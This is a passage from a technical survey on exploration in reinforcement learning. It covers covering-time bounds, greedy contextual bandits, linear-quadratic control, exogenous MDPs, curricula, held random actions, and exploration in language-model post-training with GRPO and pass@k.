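The proof has three steps:

1. From any starting point, the walk reaches a given state s within k steps with probability at least φ(s)/2.
2. About A·ln(4SA) visits to s are enough to try all its actions with high probability. They take at most 8A·ln(4SA)·k/φ(s) steps.
3. Adding up these times over all states gives the bound.

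The Cheeger constant gives κ a geometric meaning. Split the states into two parts, and divide the flow of the walk across the split by the share of time it spends in the less visited part. The smallest ratio over all splits is the Cheeger constant b, and κ lies between b²/2 and 2b. (Liu and Brunskill print the upper limit as b. This fails for a walk that alternates between two states, where b = 1 and κ = 2.)

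Both quantities are easier to bound from below when an environment has what Liu and Brunskill call locally symmetric actions. For any two states s and s′, the actions that lead from s to s′ must match one to one with those that lead back, with equal probabilities. The random walk then spends the same share of time, 1/S, in every state. If moves are also deterministic, at least one action crosses any split of the states, so b is at least 2/(SA) and κ at least 2/(SA)². Most grid worlds qualify, because a step right undoes a step left and a bump into a wall leaves the agent in place.

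In a hallway of 11 cells, φ is 1/11 everywhere, κ is about 0.04 and the bound is about 2.6 million steps. A random walk crosses the hallway in 110 steps on average, as in the earlier chain of eleven states. For n cells, the bound grows as n⁴, up to logarithmic factors, while the average crossing takes n(n − 1) steps.

### Why the length of an episode matters

Grid worlds are easy in this analysis, yet Dann and colleagues use one as an example of exponential difficulty, because their time limit leaves no room for a detour. In a continuing hallway, a step in the wrong direction delays the agent by two steps. If the episode is only as long as the shortest path, one wrong step means the agent can't reach the far end in time, so an agent that moves at random reaches the end of a hallway of n cells with probability 2^−(n−1).

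| Cells in the hallway | Average steps if the walk continues | Average steps if each episode has n − 1 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 110 | 10,240 |
| 21 | 420 | 2 × 10^7 |
| 51 | 2,550 | 6 × 10^16 |

The time limit breaks the local symmetry, because it moves the agent from any cell back to the start and no action makes the reverse jump. Longer episodes remove the problem. If an episode lasts 2n(n − 1) steps, twice the average time a random walk takes to reach the far end, the walk gets there in at least half of all episodes.

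A short route to every state does not guarantee that random action is enough. The diameter of an environment is the average number of steps the best policy needs to travel between the two states hardest to connect. In a chain of n states where one action moves right and the other returns the agent to the start, the diameter is only about n, but a random walk spends half as much time in each state as in the one before.

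The guarantee also holds only while the agent chooses every action at random. With a small ε, greedy actions can undo the agent's progress, as in the chain with a tiny reward at the left end.

Dann and colleagues define covering length for episodic problems as the number of episodes until the agent has, with probability one half, taken every action in every state at every step. If L is the covering length of the noisy policy around an estimate f, the myopic exploration gap of f is at least of order 1/√L times the loss of its greedy policy. By their main theorem, about LH²d/λ² episodes are then enough to come within λ of the optimum, ignoring the factor for the size of the function class. The bound from Liu and Brunskill's approach grows faster than L³, and Dann and colleagues show that their own bound is never worse in finite problems.

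### Taxi, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge

Liu and Brunskill use their conditions to explain why simple exploration works on some well-known test problems. In Taxi, the agent drives around a 5 × 5 grid, picks up a passenger at one of four marked places and delivers them to another. The driving moves are symmetric. Picking up and dropping off are symmetric too, provided that each can undo the other. (The paper makes the opposite proviso, that they are "not invertible", which must be a slip, since an action that nothing reverses breaks the symmetry.)

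Liu and Brunskill's argument for the video game Pong is looser. They reduce the state to the angle at which the ball last came towards the agent's paddle. They ignore the ball's speed and the walls, and assume that the opponent's return angle depends only on the angle of the agent's shot, and that each shot angle leads to a different return angle. Suppose the ball arrives at angle θ₁, and the agent's shot brings it back at angle θ₂. Exactly one shot from θ₂ then makes the next ball arrive at θ₁, so the actions are locally symmetric.

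In this simplified game, however, the agent can reach any angle from any other with one shot, so exploration would be easy even without the symmetry. The simplification also leaves out the harder question of how often random joystick moves return the ball. Liu and Brunskill offer the argument only as an intuition for why epsilon-greedy succeeds at Pong.

In Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, an explorer must cross several rooms full of traps, and death sends the explorer back to the starting point. The game therefore resembles the chain, and random play almost never gets far. Pong also restarts, but its restarts are spread more evenly over the states.

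### Actions that barely affect the next state

Random action also works when it hardly matters to the next state which action the agent takes. Every policy then visits the same places at similar rates. Dann and colleagues measure this by the multiplicative action variation δ, the smallest number for which

P(x′ | x, a) ≤ δ · P(x′ | x, a′) for all states x and x′ and all actions a and a′

At each step, the probabilities of the next state under two policies differ by at most a factor of δ, so the probabilities of being in any given state after fewer than H steps differ by at most a factor of δ^H. In that state, epsilon-greedy takes any given action with probability at least ε/A. The myopic exploration radius is therefore at most Aδ^H/ε, which contains the factor A/ε only once instead of once per step.

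If δ is at most 1 + 1/H, then δ^H is less than e, so with A = 4 and ε = 0.1 the radius is at most 109 for any horizon. By comparison, the general limit of (A/ε)^H with the same A and ε is about 7 × 10^20 for H = 13. If δ is exactly 1, actions do not affect the next state, and the problem is a contextual bandit, for which epsilon-greedy has regret of order T^(2/3).

The condition δ ≤ 1 + 1/H is strict. In a slippery hallway where the agent sometimes moves opposite to the direction it chose, the condition holds for H = 13 only if the agent moves in the chosen direction at most 52% of the time. If δ is fixed at 1.5, δ^H grows from about 195 at H = 13 to 6 × 10^8 at H = 50.

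In deterministic problems where two actions lead to different states, δ is infinite and the bound is uninformative. The ordinary hallway is such a problem, yet a random walk explores it quickly, so small action variation is sufficient but not necessary for easy exploration.

Liu and Brunskill have a similar result for an additive measure. It is the largest total absolute difference between the next-state probabilities of one action and those of the average action. If this is at most 2/(5D), where D is the diameter, the random walk reaches any given state within 5D steps with probability at least 1/20. The covering length is then of order DSA·ln(SA). For D = 10, the limit is 0.04, so an action may shift at most 2% of the probability to different states, compared with the average action.

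Rewards can vary in all these results. Liu and Brunskill mention a robot arm that can pick up a cup in several ways, all of which end with the cup in its hand but may earn very different rewards.

### Contextual bandits with varied contexts

In some one-step problems, the agent needs no random exploration. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) considers an agent that meets T individuals in turn, such as patients. For each individual, the agent sees a context vector X of features and chooses an arm, such as a treatment. Arm i gives a reward of X·βᵢ plus noise, where βᵢ is an unknown vector. The greedy agent estimates each βᵢ by least squares and always chooses the arm with the highest predicted reward. A doctor may prefer this rule for ethical reasons, because it never gives a patient a treatment that looks worse than another.

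Suppose there are two arms and each patient has a single feature, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The greedy rule assigns all the +1 patients to the arm with the higher estimate and all the −1 patients to the other, so data keeps accumulating on both arms however wrong the estimates are. Because the reward is linear in the feature, an arm's results on −1 patients also reveal its effect on +1 patients.

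Covariate diversity is the general form of this condition. There must be a constant ρ > 0 such that, for every vector u,

smallest eigenvalue of E[ X Xᵀ · 1{X·u ≥ 0} ] ≥ ρ

The condition means that if we keep only the contexts on one side of any plane through the origin, the rest still vary in every direction. With two arms, the greedy rule splits the contexts along such a plane, so each arm gets varied data at a steady rate. The condition holds for truncated Gaussian contexts, for vectors of independent ±1 features, and for a uniform distribution on a bounded region around the origin.

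The regret of the greedy agent then grows only as log T, which is the best possible rate. After t individuals, the estimates are off by about 1/√t, which changes the choice only when the two arms' expected rewards are within about 1/√t of each other. Bastani and colleagues assume that only about a 1/√t share of contexts are this close. Each wrong choice loses at most about 1/√t in expected reward, so the expected loss on individual t is about 1/t, and these losses add up to about log T. The bound is proportional to 1/ρ², where ρ measures the diversity of the contexts, so halving the diversity quadruples the bound.

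Two small changes to the problem break the guarantee:

- **An intercept.** If each arm also has a constant payoff that is the same for everybody, one arm can look worse for all individuals at once. The greedy agent then never chooses it again, as with the unlucky slot machine in the arcade's back room.
- **A third arm.** With the ±1 feature and estimates of 1, 0.2 and −1, the agent gives the first arm to all +1 individuals and the third arm to all −1 individuals. The second arm gets nobody, even if its true coefficient is 2.

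In these cases, the greedy agent still succeeds in some runs, and it succeeds more often with less noise, fewer arms and more random samples at the start. But because it fails permanently in a fixed share of runs, its average regret grows in proportion to T.

Bastani and colleagues propose Greedy-First, an algorithm that starts greedily and, after an initial period, checks in each round t whether the smallest eigenvalue of each arm's data matrix is at least ρt/4, where ρ is a constant. If any arm's eigenvalue is smaller, that arm's data are not varied enough, and the algorithm switches to a standard method with forced exploration. Its regret over T rounds grows as log T whether or not the contexts are diverse. With two arms and diverse contexts, it very probably never switches. The user has to supply ρ or estimate it from the initial period, and the algorithm can switch needlessly if that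 period is short.

Diverse contexts may be common in practice. Bastani and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Bietti and others in which the greedy algorithm had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets.

### Linear-quadratic control

Control engineers have long studied a multi-step problem in which Gaussian noise around the greedy policy is the best possible way to explore. The state x and the control u are vectors of numbers, and the next state is

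x′ = Mx + Nu + w

where M and N are unknown matrices and w is random noise. The cost at each step is a known quadratic function of x and u, which penalises both distance from the target state and effort. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, use this problem, the linear-quadratic regulator, to introduce optimal control. The best policy is linear, u = Kx, and can be calculated from M and N.

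For example, let x be a room's temperature minus its target, in degrees, and let u be the amount of heating, with negative values for cooling. If M = N = 1 and the cost is x² + u², the best K is about −0.62, so a room that is one degree too cold gets 0.62 units of heat.

An engineer who does not know M and N can use certainty equivalence, estimating them from data and then calculating K as if the estimates were exact. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved that the extra cost of this policy grows with the square of the estimation error, so halving the error cuts the extra cost to a quarter. An earlier method that took the uncertainty into account had only a linear guarantee, which is much weaker when the estimates are good. The growth is quadratic because cost varies smoothly with K and is therefore nearly flat around the best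 K.

This flatness also explains why exploring with noise adds little regret. Gaussian noise of variance σ² in the control adds about σ² to the regret per step, or σ²T over T steps. It also makes the squared estimation error about 1/(σ²T), which adds about 1/σ² over the same period. The two terms are equal when σ² is about 1/√T, and the regret is then of order √T. In a bandit, the loss is proportional to the estimation error rather than its square, and the same balancing gives regret of order T^(2/3).

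Simchowitz and Foster (2020) proved in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* that no algorithm, however it explores, can achieve regret of lower order than √(dᵤ²dₓT), where dₓ is the number of state variables and dᵤ the number of controls. Certainty equivalence with Gaussian noise achieves this order if the agent re-estimates M and N after periods that double in length. The earlier bound for this kind of method was √((dₓ + dᵤ)³T), which is more than 11 times larger for 20 state variables and two controls.

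The lower bound refuted a conjecture that regret could grow as slowly as log T. It also shows why the agent needs some noise in its actions. If it always plays u = Kx, the next state is (M + NK)x + w, so it can learn only the value of M + NK from the data. In the heating example, this value is 0.38. A room with M = 1.31 and N = 1.5 gives the same 0.38 under the same policy, so without noise in its actions the agent could never tell the two rooms apart, even though the second room's best K is −0.68.

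The random disturbances w supply the rest of the exploration. They keep moving the state, so the agent can learn M + NK quickly without adding noise of its own. Errors in estimating M + NK add only about dₓ²·log T to the regret.

Deep exploration helps little here because the same M and N apply in every state. The agent can learn them wherever it is, so it doesn't need to travel to a remote state.

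The guarantee requires a starting policy that keeps the system stable. If M = 1.3 and the agent does nothing, a deviation of one degree grows to about 500,000 degrees in 50 steps. If the system is stable without control, the agent can start with K = 0. The constants in the proofs are large. For the heating example, Simchowitz and Foster's bound on the extra cost is about 6,700 times the squared error, and it applies only when the errors in M and N are below about 0.0017.

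### Problems whose only unknown is outside randomness

Greedy action is also enough when the agent cannot influence what it has to learn. For example, a shop that orders stock every day knows how orders and sales change its inventory and what each outcome earns, but it does not know the demand, which does not depend on its orders. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) study such problems, which they call exogenous Markov decision processes, in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* The state has an internal part that the agent controls (the stock) and an external part that evolves on its own (the demand).

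Suppose the shop has 3 items, orders 2 more and then sees a demand of 4, which leaves it with 1 item. It can also work out that an order of 5 would have left 4 items, and what that would have earned. The shop can therefore use each day's demand to test every possible policy, and it learns nothing extra by trying unusual orders.

In the simplest version, with one step and A actions, the agent picks the action that would have earned the most on average so far. Its regret over T rounds is of order √(T·log A), compared with √(AT) for the best algorithm in an ordinary bandit, and log A is about 4.6 when there are 100 actions.

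For longer episodes, Liang and colleagues analyse an agent that predicts and then optimises. It estimates the transition probabilities between outside states from their observed frequencies, then works backwards from the last step to compute the best policy under these estimates. It adds no bonus or noise. If each reward is at most 1 and there are |Ξ| outside states, the regret is of order H²|Ξ|√T, up to logarithmic factors.

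This bound does not depend on the number of stock levels or possible orders. For a shop with 10,000 stock levels, 20 order sizes, 10 demand levels and H = 10, the bound is about 1,000√T. In a general problem with as many states and actions, no algorithm can guarantee regret below about 45,000√T.

The usual proof for optimistic methods fails here because a greedy agent may underestimate values and never follow the optimal policy's path. Liang and colleagues instead analyze the path the optimal policy would have taken under the same sequence of demands that the agent saw. The accuracy of the value estimates along that path depends only on how often each outside state has occurred, which is the same for all policies.

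The approach also extends to continuous internal states, such as the charge of a battery whose owner trades electricity at changing prices. The agent fits a linear value function on a fixed grid of charge levels. The regret still grows as √T if the features represent the values exactly, and otherwise includes an additional loss proportional to T.

In the experiments, the greedy agents had lower regret than optimistic versions of the same algorithms, but the theorem does not explain this result. The smaller test had 5 internal states, 5 outside states, 3 actions, H = 5 and 250 episodes. For these values the theorem's regret bound is about 2,000 even without constants, which is more than the largest possible regret of 1,250.

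The argument works only if the shop sees the full demand. If it has 3 items left, orders none and sells out, it knows only that demand was at least 3, so it cannot tell what a larger order would have earned.

The guarantee also fails if the agent does not know the rewards or how its actions change the internal state. With unknown rewards, a one-step problem is an ordinary bandit, where acting greedily has regret proportional to T. The same failure occurs with unknown transitions when two actions lead, with unknown probabilities, to states with different rewards.

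Liang and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for pure exploitation, but their proof shows only that greedy agents fail on some problems without it. In the contextual bandits of Bastani and colleagues, the rewards are unknown, yet a greedy agent does as well as any other when the contexts vary enough. Liang and colleagues list further exceptions. Civitavecchia and Papini proved a similar result for greedy value learning over several steps when the features vary enough, and Bayati and others proved that a greedy agent can do well in a bandit with very many arms.

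## Changing the problem so that simple exploration suffices

When an environment has none of these properties, the designer can often change the training set-up. Hallway and deep-sea environments are hard because the agent must make a long run of correct choices before it sees any reward. The designer can add easier tasks that reward shorter runs, or make each random action last several steps so that long runs are more likely. Training can also start from a pretrained policy, such as a language model, which may already make most of the choices correctly.

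### Learning many tasks together

Xu and colleagues study an agent that learns a set of tasks with the same states, actions and horizon. It explores each task with the noisy policies of all of them. In every round, the agent does the following:

1. It fits Q-values for each task to that task's own data.
2. It adds epsilon-greedy noise to the greedy policy of each task.
3. For every task, it picks one of these noisy policies at random, plays it for a whole episode, and adds the episode to that task's data.

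Consider a hallway with 50 tasks, whose goals lie 1 to 50 steps from the start, and episodes that leave no time for a detour. An agent that trains only on the farthest goal and flips a coin at every step reaches it once in 2^50 episodes, or about 10^15. Now suppose the agent has already learned to reach the goal at distance 49. It can then reach distance 50 by following that policy for 49 steps and taking one random step forward. Xu and colleagues set the probability of a random action at step h to ε_h = 1/(h+1), so the chance of this is

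1/2 × 2/3 × … × 49/50 × 1/51 = 1/2,550

One success is enough because the hallway is deterministic. The formula treats every random action as a change of direction. If half of the random actions repeat the greedy move, the chance rises to about 1 in 640.

Because the noise shrinks during the episode, long runs without a random step stay fairly likely. The chance that the first n steps contain no random one is 1/(n+1). A constant ε of 0.1 has a slightly better chance of taking its first random step exactly at distance 50, about 1 in 1,750, but that chance falls exponentially with distance. At distance 200 it is about 1 in 13 billion, compared with 1 in 40,200 for the shrinking noise.

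### Curricula and relabelled goals

The agent does not know which policy is useful, so it picks the right neighbour only once in 50 episodes. It also spends an episode on every task in each round. A designer who knows the right order can avoid both inefficiencies with a curriculum, a sequence of tasks in which each prepares the agent for the next. Xu and colleagues prove that if some curriculum works in C episodes, their method needs at most about |M|²·C episodes, where |M| is the number of tasks.

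Hindsight experience replay, a common technique for agents with many goals, removes one of the two factors. The agent collects an episode while pursuing one goal, then recalculates the rewards as if it had been pursuing another. An attempt to reach distance 49 that overshoots by one step counts as a success for distance 50. This works when the tasks differ only in their rewards, because a single episode then provides data for all of them.

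The table shows the average number of episodes in the hallway if every policy the agent has not yet learned walks backwards.

| Training method | Episodes to learn the hallway |
|---|---|
| Coin flips, farthest goal only | 10^15 |
| All 50 tasks, each explored with a randomly chosen policy | 1.1 × 10^8 |
| The same, with every episode relabelled for all 50 goals | 2.2 × 10^6 |
| Goals in order, with ε_h = 1/(h+1) | 44,000 |
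| Goals in order, with a constant ε of 1/i for goal i | 3,400 |

Xu and colleagues show that a good curriculum exists for every deterministic problem with a single reward. Its i-th task rewards the agent for reaching the i-th state on the optimal path, and with this curriculum epsilon-greedy needs on the order of AH² episodes, up to a logarithmic factor. The proof uses the optimal path to build these tasks, but a designer doesn't know that path for a new problem.

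### The gap for a set of tasks

The myopic exploration gap extends to several tasks. Let f contain a value estimate f_M for each task M, and let expl(f) be the mixture that picks one task's noisy policy at random for each episode. Then

α(f) = max over tasks M, policies π′ and c ≥ 1 of [ V_M(π′) − V_M(π^(f_M)) ] / √c

The conditions on c are the same as before, except that the mixture replaces the single noisy policy. The gap is large if the agent can easily detect an improvement in at least one task. In the hallway, that task is always reaching the nearest goal that the agent has not yet learned to reach.

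The number of episodes needed to come within λ of the optimum in every task is at most of order

|M|²·H²·d·ln c / α²

again leaving out the size of the function class and other logarithms. The smallest gap and largest radius now range over all estimates that lose more than λ in some task. One factor of |M| comes from counting the bad rounds of each task separately, and the other from playing an episode in every task per round. Mixing the policies can also shrink the gap by a factor of √|M|, which adds a third factor of |M| through 1/α². Tasks that are easy on their own therefore stay easy in the mixture, but the guarantee becomes weaker.

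Xu and colleagues call a set of tasks diverse if the gap has a useful lower bound for every bad estimate. A finite problem meets this condition with one task for each state and step, which rewards only being in that state at that step. They state that 1/α² is then of order A·|M|·H, but their hallway formula gives H² instead of H for ε_h = 1/(h+1). A constant ε of about 1/H would give H. Either way the bound is polynomial, while the gap for the farthest goal alone can be as small as 2^(−H/2).

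For 50 states and H = 50, this recipe requires 2,500 tasks, so |M|² alone is about 6 million. An optimistic algorithm that learned every task separately would have a much better guarantee. The multitask result still matters because the agent needs only ordinary regression, not optimistic search.

### The walking robot experiment

Xu and colleagues tested the diversity idea on BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot that must cross stumps of varying height and spacing. They trained it on three narrow ranges of stump height and counted how many of 121 test tasks it mastered, averaged over ten runs.

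| Stump heights in training | Tasks mastered out of 121 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.3 | 28.1 | 6.1 |
| 1.3–1.6 | 41.6 | 9.8 |
| 2.6–3.0 | 11.5 | 10.9 |

Training on medium-height stumps worked best. It also produced the most varied features in the robot's neural network, and an existing algorithm that automatically chooses training tasks tended to pick similar heights.

The experiment supports the advice to train on tasks of medium difficulty, but it does not test the theorem. The robot learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that adjusts the policy directly, instead of the policy-sharing algorithm, and the experiment did not measure the gap. All three training ranges were about equally narrow, so they differed more in difficulty than in variety. Medium stumps are also closer on average to the rest of the test set, which could produce the same ranking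 without any effect on exploration.

### Holding a random action for several steps

Epsilon-greedy rarely moves far from the greedy path because it draws each random action separately. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020) proposed repeating each random action for a random number of steps. The method, εz-greedy, follows the greedy policy with probability 1 − ε at each step. Otherwise it draws an action and a duration n, and takes that action n times.

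The probability of a duration n is proportional to 1/n². About 61% of durations are a single step, but about 1.2% last 50 steps or more. In a deep sea with 50 rows where the same action always means "right", an agent that repeats exploratory actions for these durations, with ε = 0.1, holds "right" all the way down about once in 1,600 episodes. If the greedy action is always left, epsilon-greedy with the same ε goes right at every step about once in 10^65 episodes.

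The slow decay of these probabilities matters because distant rewards stay out of reach if the probability of long durations falls exponentially. But if the agent draws the duration uniformly from a very wide range, it spends nearly all its time exploring. Ecologists use a similar rule, called a Lévy flight, to describe how some animals search for food.

Dabney and colleagues tested the method on 57 Atari video games. A score of 1 matches human performance, and the human gap measures how far the agent falls short of humans on average. The table shows results for R2D2, an agent based on Q-learning, after 30 billion frames.

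| Exploration method added to R2D2 | Median score | Human gap |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond its usual epsilon-greedy | 16.44 | 0.102 |
| Held random actions | 17.77 | 0.077 |
| Bonus for unfamiliar states | 11.14 | 0.151 |
| Several value networks, one chosen per episode | 16.62 | 0.096 |

Held actions reduced the gap to human performance by about a quarter. The bonus for unfamiliar states often did better on the hardest exploration games but lowered scores on many others. With Rainbow, another agent, held actions scored only slightly higher than plain epsilon-greedy, with a median of 2.30 against 2.26.

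The method assumes that an action has a similar effect in many states. Persistence hurts in Osband and colleagues' deep sea problem, where the action that moves right changes from cell to cell. Favouring repeated actions there leaves less probability for the mixed sequence the agent needs. Persistence also works badly in mazes that turn every few steps and in grids full of mines that end the episode. Repeating a random action for a long time can waste thousands of steps against a wall.

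### Starting from a pretrained policy

Suppose a task requires 50 correct decisions in a row, and the agent starts with a policy that makes each one correctly with probability 0.9. Without any exploration method, it succeeds about once in 194 attempts, compared with about once in 10^15 for a policy that flips a coin at each decision. A good starting policy therefore produces the successes that training needs.

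Language models are the most common example. Pretraining on text produces a base model, which writes a response as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to give responses that earn a reward, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. The model explores by sampling its own responses. Raising the sampling temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely, as a smaller β does in softmax exploration.

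Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure the quality of the starting policy by its coverage coefficient:

C_cov = max over prompts x and responses y of π⋆(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

Here π_ref is the base model and π⋆ is the best policy after accounting for a penalty for moving away from the base model. The coefficient is roughly the number of responses one must draw from the base model to get a good one by chance. In the example above, a policy that always succeeds has a coefficient of 194 if only one sequence of decisions is correct.

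Their analysis counts the rewards the agent requests separately from the responses it samples. In most of the theory discussed so far, these two numbers are the same. Standard training methods request a reward for each response, so both numbers grow with C_cov. Deep exploration can make the number of requested rewards independent of C_cov. But Foster and colleagues prove that the number of sampled responses must still grow with C_cov, up to a limit set by the penalty, unless the algorithm requests rewards for a constant fraction of all possible responses.

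The proof uses a problem with a single good response, which the base model almost never produces. An algorithm can sample from the base model until this response appears, which takes about C_cov samples. Or it can try other settings of the model's parameters until one makes the response likely, which takes a number of tries exponential in the number of features.

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that keeps both the number of samples and the number of rewards within polynomial factors of the best possible. It draws many pairs of responses from the base model, but requests rewards only for pairs whose features differ in a way that the pairs already scored do not capture. The base model's coverage determines how many samples it draws, while the number of rewards depends mainly on the number of features and the required accuracy. Requesting few rewards is useful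 when each one requires an expert's judgement or a slow computation. The analysis assumes that the trained policies are linear in known features, apart from the softmax, which is a large simplification of a neural network.

Under further assumptions, the agent can explore one decision at a time, and coverage of single tokens replaces coverage of whole responses. In the example, the coefficient falls from 194 to about 1.1.

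*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for methods that adjust the policy directly. Training takes polynomially many steps if the base model's probability of the right response is at least inverse-polynomial, but may take exponentially many if the base model does little better than uniform guessing.

### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

Many methods for training language models compare several responses to the same problem. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes n responses, and each gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, divides by the standard deviation, and makes responses with positive results more likely. If all n responses fail, every result is zero, and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

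*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) calculates the probability that a group of n responses contains both a success and a failure. If each response succeeds independently with probability p, this probability is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate p | Groups of 8 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 8% | 47% |

The paper recommends using a pilot run with the base model to choose the group size. At a success rate of 1%, a group needs about 230 responses to have a 90% chance of being informative. Larger groups let hard problems contribute regularly to the updates, although they do not raise the success rate per response. No practical group size helps when the success rate is 10^−9.

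Several experiments show the same dependence on the starting success rate. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained video models to solve puzzles with a pass-or-fail reward. In 1,000 steps, success rose from 66.1% to 72.9% on mazes but only from 2.4% to 2.5% on the puzzle FlowFree.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. Only about 5% of the model's attempts passed any test, and it gained no new ability to fix bugs even after training became stable. The training set had only about 280 problems, which may also have limited learning.

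*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tests the cause more directly by changing the starting probability while keeping the reward the same. On a mathematics task, a model that had first seen the correct derivation in supervised training reached about 85% accuracy, while the unmodified model stalled near 10%.

### Easier tasks for language models

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a task on which the base model, with 1.5 billion parameters, never succeeds. The model reads a list of connections describing a star-shaped graph and must write out the path from the centre to a given endpoint. In the hard version, the graph has ten branches of ten nodes each.

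Plain training failed, and so did three methods intended for sparse rewards. Two of these score the intermediate steps of a response by how often continuations from each step succeed. In the basic set-up no continuation succeeded, so these scores were zero too. Scores from a stronger model that could solve the task gave a signal, but training still failed, and the responses often degenerated into repetition. The last method, which rewards getting at least one correct answer in several attempts, also became unstable. All four methods solved a smaller version of the task with three branches of three nodes, where the base model initially succeeded about 20% of the time.

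The remedy was to change the training data. When half of the problems had five branches of five nodes, plain training solved the hard version too. Not every easy task helped:

- With two branches of five nodes, the model learned to check only two branches before answering.
- With five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer in the list without searching.

In both cases it mastered the easy half of the data but failed on the hard half. A mixture of all four difficulties worked, so the designer did not have to know in advance which easier task would help.

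This resembles the hallway, where the policy for one goal explores for the next. After training on the five-by-five graphs alone, the model solved about 65% of the ten-by-ten ones. But here a single network learns all the tasks, and skills transfer through its shared parameters. Prakash and Buvanesh tested only one small model on one artificial task, and their remedy requires some success on the easier problems.

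### Does training find solutions the base model almost never produces?

Researchers study this question using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 indicates what share of problems the model can solve at all.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On a set of hard competition problems, the base model could also solve almost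 every problem that the trained model solved.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success at large k, since a wrong argument can end in the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 school mathematics problems they checked. Base models also succeeded at large k in programming, where guesses rarely pass all the tests.

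*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised pass@k by 10 to 30 percentage points, as evidence that training does more than rerank existing answers. Several of the trained models in the comparison by Yue and colleagues came from that project, and their lead disappeared at larger k. A gain at a modest k can mean only that the model needs fewer samples to find answers it could already produce.

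A small k also makes problems look less solvable than they are. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) follows 3,795 problems that the model failed in all of its first eight attempts. During training, the model solved about 65% of them at least once. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that a model with a 5% success rate on a problem is almost certain to solve it within 256 attempts. Such a model has a 66% chance of failing eight times in a row and, without any learning, a 71% chance of solving the problem at least once in 24 attempts. Average accuracy on the 3,795 problems also rose, to about 49%, which luck alone does not explain, but a rise from 5% to 49% would fit the sceptical view as well as the optimistic one.

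*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that training can go further. Sun, Cao and colleagues invented a programming language based on an old puzzle game, so the base model could not have seen solutions during pretraining. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each, which puts its average success rate below about 1 in 4,000. Training with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress.

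Sun and colleagues then trained in two stages:

1. For about 100 steps, the reward was the share of tests that a program passed. Partial scores rose, but fewer than 1% of programs passed every test.
2. The reward then switched to pass or fail. For about 450 steps the success rate stayed below 1%, and then it rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

The partial credit acted like the breadcrumbs in the helpful grid world, but it was not enough alone. Progress stopped when the agent trained only on the share of tests passed. The trained models handled harder or recombined versions of familiar problems, but performed poorly when a new problem required a different kind of solution.

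The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Yue and colleagues tested training that rewarded only correct answers, and this kind of training also failed on the hard programming tasks of Sun and colleagues. Training succeeded on those tasks after Sun and colleagues added an intermediate reward that the model could already earn. Most mathematics problems offer no such partial credit, because checking the steps of a proof or calculation is much harder than running a set of tests.

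A stronger model can supply the missing steps instead. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang et al., 2026) used 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of what a model could solve. It then trained the model on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 problems near that limit, continued with GRPO, and repeated the cycle three times. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while it fell by 0.5 points with plain reinforcement learning. The gain shows that a little outside information can help a lot, but not that the model could have found these solutions by exploring.

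### Making the samples more varied

Other methods try to get more varied responses from the model itself. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) rewards a set of responses for being accurate together and for using different strategies, and reports higher pass@k. *ExTra* (2026) raised average pass@16 on six benchmarks from 66.4% to 73.2%, and *Guided-RLVR* (2026) matched or beat standard training methods at pass@128 on three mathematics competitions. *ExTra*'s improvement at k = 16 is weak evidence about the limit of a model's abilities, since the base models in the study by Yue and colleagues often overtook the trained ones only at larger k.

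*Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) notes that a model's responses can differ in their tokens and still follow the same template. It argues for giving the model different instructions during training, so that it tries approaches it would otherwise rarely use.

*Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots that follow written commands. A second model uses the robot's failures to rewrite the command, and the robot follows the new wording for the episode. Like randomized value functions, the method makes one random choice per episode. With it, robots learned some tasks on which the original policy had never succeeded. They could already make the necessary movements, and a different command was enough to produce them.

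## Benchmark evidence and the choice of a method

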